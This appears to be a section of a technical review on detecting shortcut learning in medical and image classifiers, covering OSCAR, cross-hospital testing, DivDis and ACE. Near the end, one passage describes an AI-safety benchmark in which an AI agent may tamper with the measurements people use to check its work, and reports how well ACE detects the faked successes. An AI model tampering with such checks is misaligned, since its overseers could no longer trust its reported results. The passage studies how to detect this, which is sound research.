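### Comparing where models look

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that uses heatmaps without requiring anyone to recognise what they show. OSCAR compares three models: the model under test, $T$; a model, $B$, trained on the same task with data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels; and a model, $S$, trained to predict the attribute itself.

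OSCAR divides every test image into regions and ranks them by their importance in each model's heatmap. It takes the median rank of each region over all images, which gives one ranking per model, and computes the correlations $r$ between the rankings. The main result is the partial correlation between $T$ and $S$:

$$\rho_{TS\cdot B}=\frac{r_{TS}-r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

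The partial correlation removes the similarity that the balanced model can account for. Suppose the balanced model's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the tested model's ranking and 0.6 with the attribute model's. If the tested and attribute models' rankings have a correlation of 0.48, that is no more than we would expect from the other two correlations (0.8 × 0.6), and the partial correlation is zero. If they have a correlation of 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.67.

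In one experiment, networks learned to detect effusion in chest X-rays, and sex was the attribute. Only 50 of the 10,000 training images went against the correlation between effusion and sex. The partial correlation was 0.91 for one standard network, and it fell towards zero as the team added more exceptions. In a similar experiment with hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, it started at 0.96 and became negative. Achara and colleagues think a change of sign indicates a cue in a specific place, such as the lower face, and a gradual fall indicates one spread across the image. That is plausible, but two datasets aren't much evidence for a general rule.

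A frozen-network test like the one Glocker and colleagues criticised would have missed the difference, because sex was almost as easy to predict from the features of the balanced X-ray model (AUC 0.909) as from those of the biased one (0.924).

The researchers also used OSCAR's maps to weaken the suspect regions while a model was running. For one network that classified hair colour, this raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffled maps gave an average of 21.1%. This is strong evidence that the map marked something the model used. For effusion, the same network improved only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and another type of network got slightly worse.

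OSCAR needs attribute labels to train two of its three models. It also needs images that line up with each other and heatmaps that reflect what the models do. Two models can also rely on the same region for different reasons. For example, one might use the lower chest to detect fluid and another might use it to detect breast tissue. The balanced model can only partly correct for this.

### Testing at another hospital

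One way to test for a hidden attribute is to try the model on data from another hospital, which doesn't require a list of attributes or an outline of the relevant region. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from these two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

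Other networks could identify which of the two sources an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Knowing the source would be very useful for predicting pneumonia, since ranking the images by source alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

The network wasn't necessarily worse at reading the Indiana images. Within Mount Sinai it scored 0.805, and within the NIH data 0.733, so its score in Indiana was at least as good as either. The 0.931 was misleadingly high because it included the easy comparison between a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at the NIH. (The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so that score is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885.)

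Zech and colleagues also varied the pneumonia rates at the two training sites. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training sites. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one site as at the other, the network did better on images from the training sites but not on those from Indiana.

Testing a model on data from a second hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut is less strongly correlated with the diagnosis there. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) studied pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, so the drain shows that someone has already made the diagnosis. They trained networks on the CheXpert dataset and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH data. The table gives the AUC for three selections of patients with pneumothorax.

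| Test data | All with drains | Half with drains | None with drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.847 | 0.810 | 0.767 |
| NIH | 0.811 | 0.744 | 0.655 |

In both collections, the networks did better on patients with drains. This may be partly because those patients had more obvious collapses, but the drain also seems to be a shortcut that works in both collections. If every NIH patient with a collapsed lung had been given a drain, the networks would have scored 0.811 there, almost the same as their 0.810 on the mixed CheXpert data, and the external test would have looked like a success. The researchers could discover this because drains are visible and can be labeled, which isn't possible for a cue that is imperceptible and unrecorded.

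### Classifiers that disagree

Another approach is to train several classifiers that all fit the data but rely on different features. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, explain their method, DivDis, with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background both label every photograph correctly, so these photographs can't show which classifier to prefer. But the two would disagree about a cow in the desert, and the correct label for that photograph would show which one to use.

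DivDis needs a second set of photographs without labels, in which animals and backgrounds occur in new combinations. It trains classifiers $f_1,f_2,\dots$ to minimise

$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j} I\big(f_i(x);f_j(x)\big)$$

The loss $L$ measures errors on the labelled photographs. $I$ is the mutual information between two classifiers' answers on the unlabelled ones, so the second term rewards statistically independent answers. Rewarding disagreement directly wouldn't work as well, because a classifier and its opposite always disagree but use the same feature. An optional third term stops a classifier from giving the same answer for every photograph. A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the classifiers disagree most, and keeps the classifier that gets the most of them right.

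Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds whose training data had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Choosing between two DivDis classifiers gave 82.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 36.0% for choosing the same way between two ordinary networks. With four labels, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128. It also reached 90.4% at detecting tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, where nobody had planted a shortcut, compared with 86.7% for the best other method tested.

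This could work for an attribute that people can't perceive, because the extra labels are for the task rather than the attribute. A doctor who can't see race in an X-ray can still find out whether the patient had pneumonia, perhaps from a later scan. But the method doesn't reveal what the rejected classifier was relying on.

DivDis works best if the two features disagree on about half of the new examples. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call this share the mix rate, $r$. If cows and camels are equally common, and so are grass and sand, the mutual information between animal and background is

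$$I=1+r\log_2 r+(1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

The mutual information between the correct pair of classifiers is zero at $r=0.5$ but 0.53 bits at $r=0.1$. At $r=0.1$, DivDis therefore penalises the correct pair and pushes the classifiers towards disagreements that don't reflect either feature. D-BAT, a related method, encourages as much disagreement as possible and works best at $r=1$.

ACE needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. It picks the new examples on which its classifiers are most likely to disagree, up to the share given by the bound, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those. Averaged over six datasets, a bound of 0.1 worked best when the true mix rate was 0.1. A bound of 0.5 worked best when the true rate was 0.5 or higher, but worked poorly when the true rate was below 0.5.

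On the original Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy was 70.9% for ACE with a bound of 0.5, 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. ACE reached only 53.9% with a bound of 0.1, so the choice of bound matters. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the bound until the error on held-out data increases sharply, but they used the true rates to decide what counts as sharp.

Another test of ACE used a problem from AI safety, in which an AI agent may tamper with the measurements that people use to check its work. In the trusted training examples, good measurements always mean a good outcome. In the untrusted examples, some good measurements are fake. On one of two datasets, ACE separated real from fake successes almost as well as the best method, which looks for evidence of tampering in the individual measurements. On the other dataset, ACE did less well, but still better than DivDis.

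Both DivDis and ACE can fail if the classifiers differ in some other way. For example, one classifier might rely on the lighting and the other on the background, and then neither would recognise the animal. Training more classifiers would help, but someone has to decide how many.

### When the attribute never varies on its own

Suppose X-ray machines everywhere have a setting for very sick patients that sharpens the lungs very slightly. No person can see the sharpening, no hospital records the setting, and in every available image it goes with pneumonia. Let $f_C$ be a classifier that recognises the disease and $f_A$ one that recognises the sharpening. Then

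$$f_C(x)=f_A(x)\quad\text{for every available image }x$$

More images of the same kind can't separate the two, and neither can images from a second hospital with the same machines. The other tests fail for the reasons in the table.

| Test | Why it misses the sharpening |
|---|---|
| Predicting the attribute from a frozen network | There are no records of the setting to train the new layer |
| Data AUDIT | The setting isn't among the recorded attributes |
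| Shortcut testing | The second output has nothing to predict |
| Masking | Covering the lungs hides the sharpening and the disease together |
| OSCAR | Nobody can train the attribute model or balance the data |
| DivDis and ACE | There is no image on which the two classifiers should disagree |

Masking comes closest to testing for a hidden attribute without seeing it. If the sharpening extended beyond the lungs, networks could still detect pneumonia with the lungs covered, and the researchers would know that something was wrong but not what it was.

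The correlation doesn't have to be perfect for the tests to fail. If the sharpening misled a classifier in one image out of 100,000, a collection of 10,000 images would have only about a 10% chance of containing such a case:

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.095$$

Even then, anyone who reviewed that single image would probably take it for a labelling mistake.
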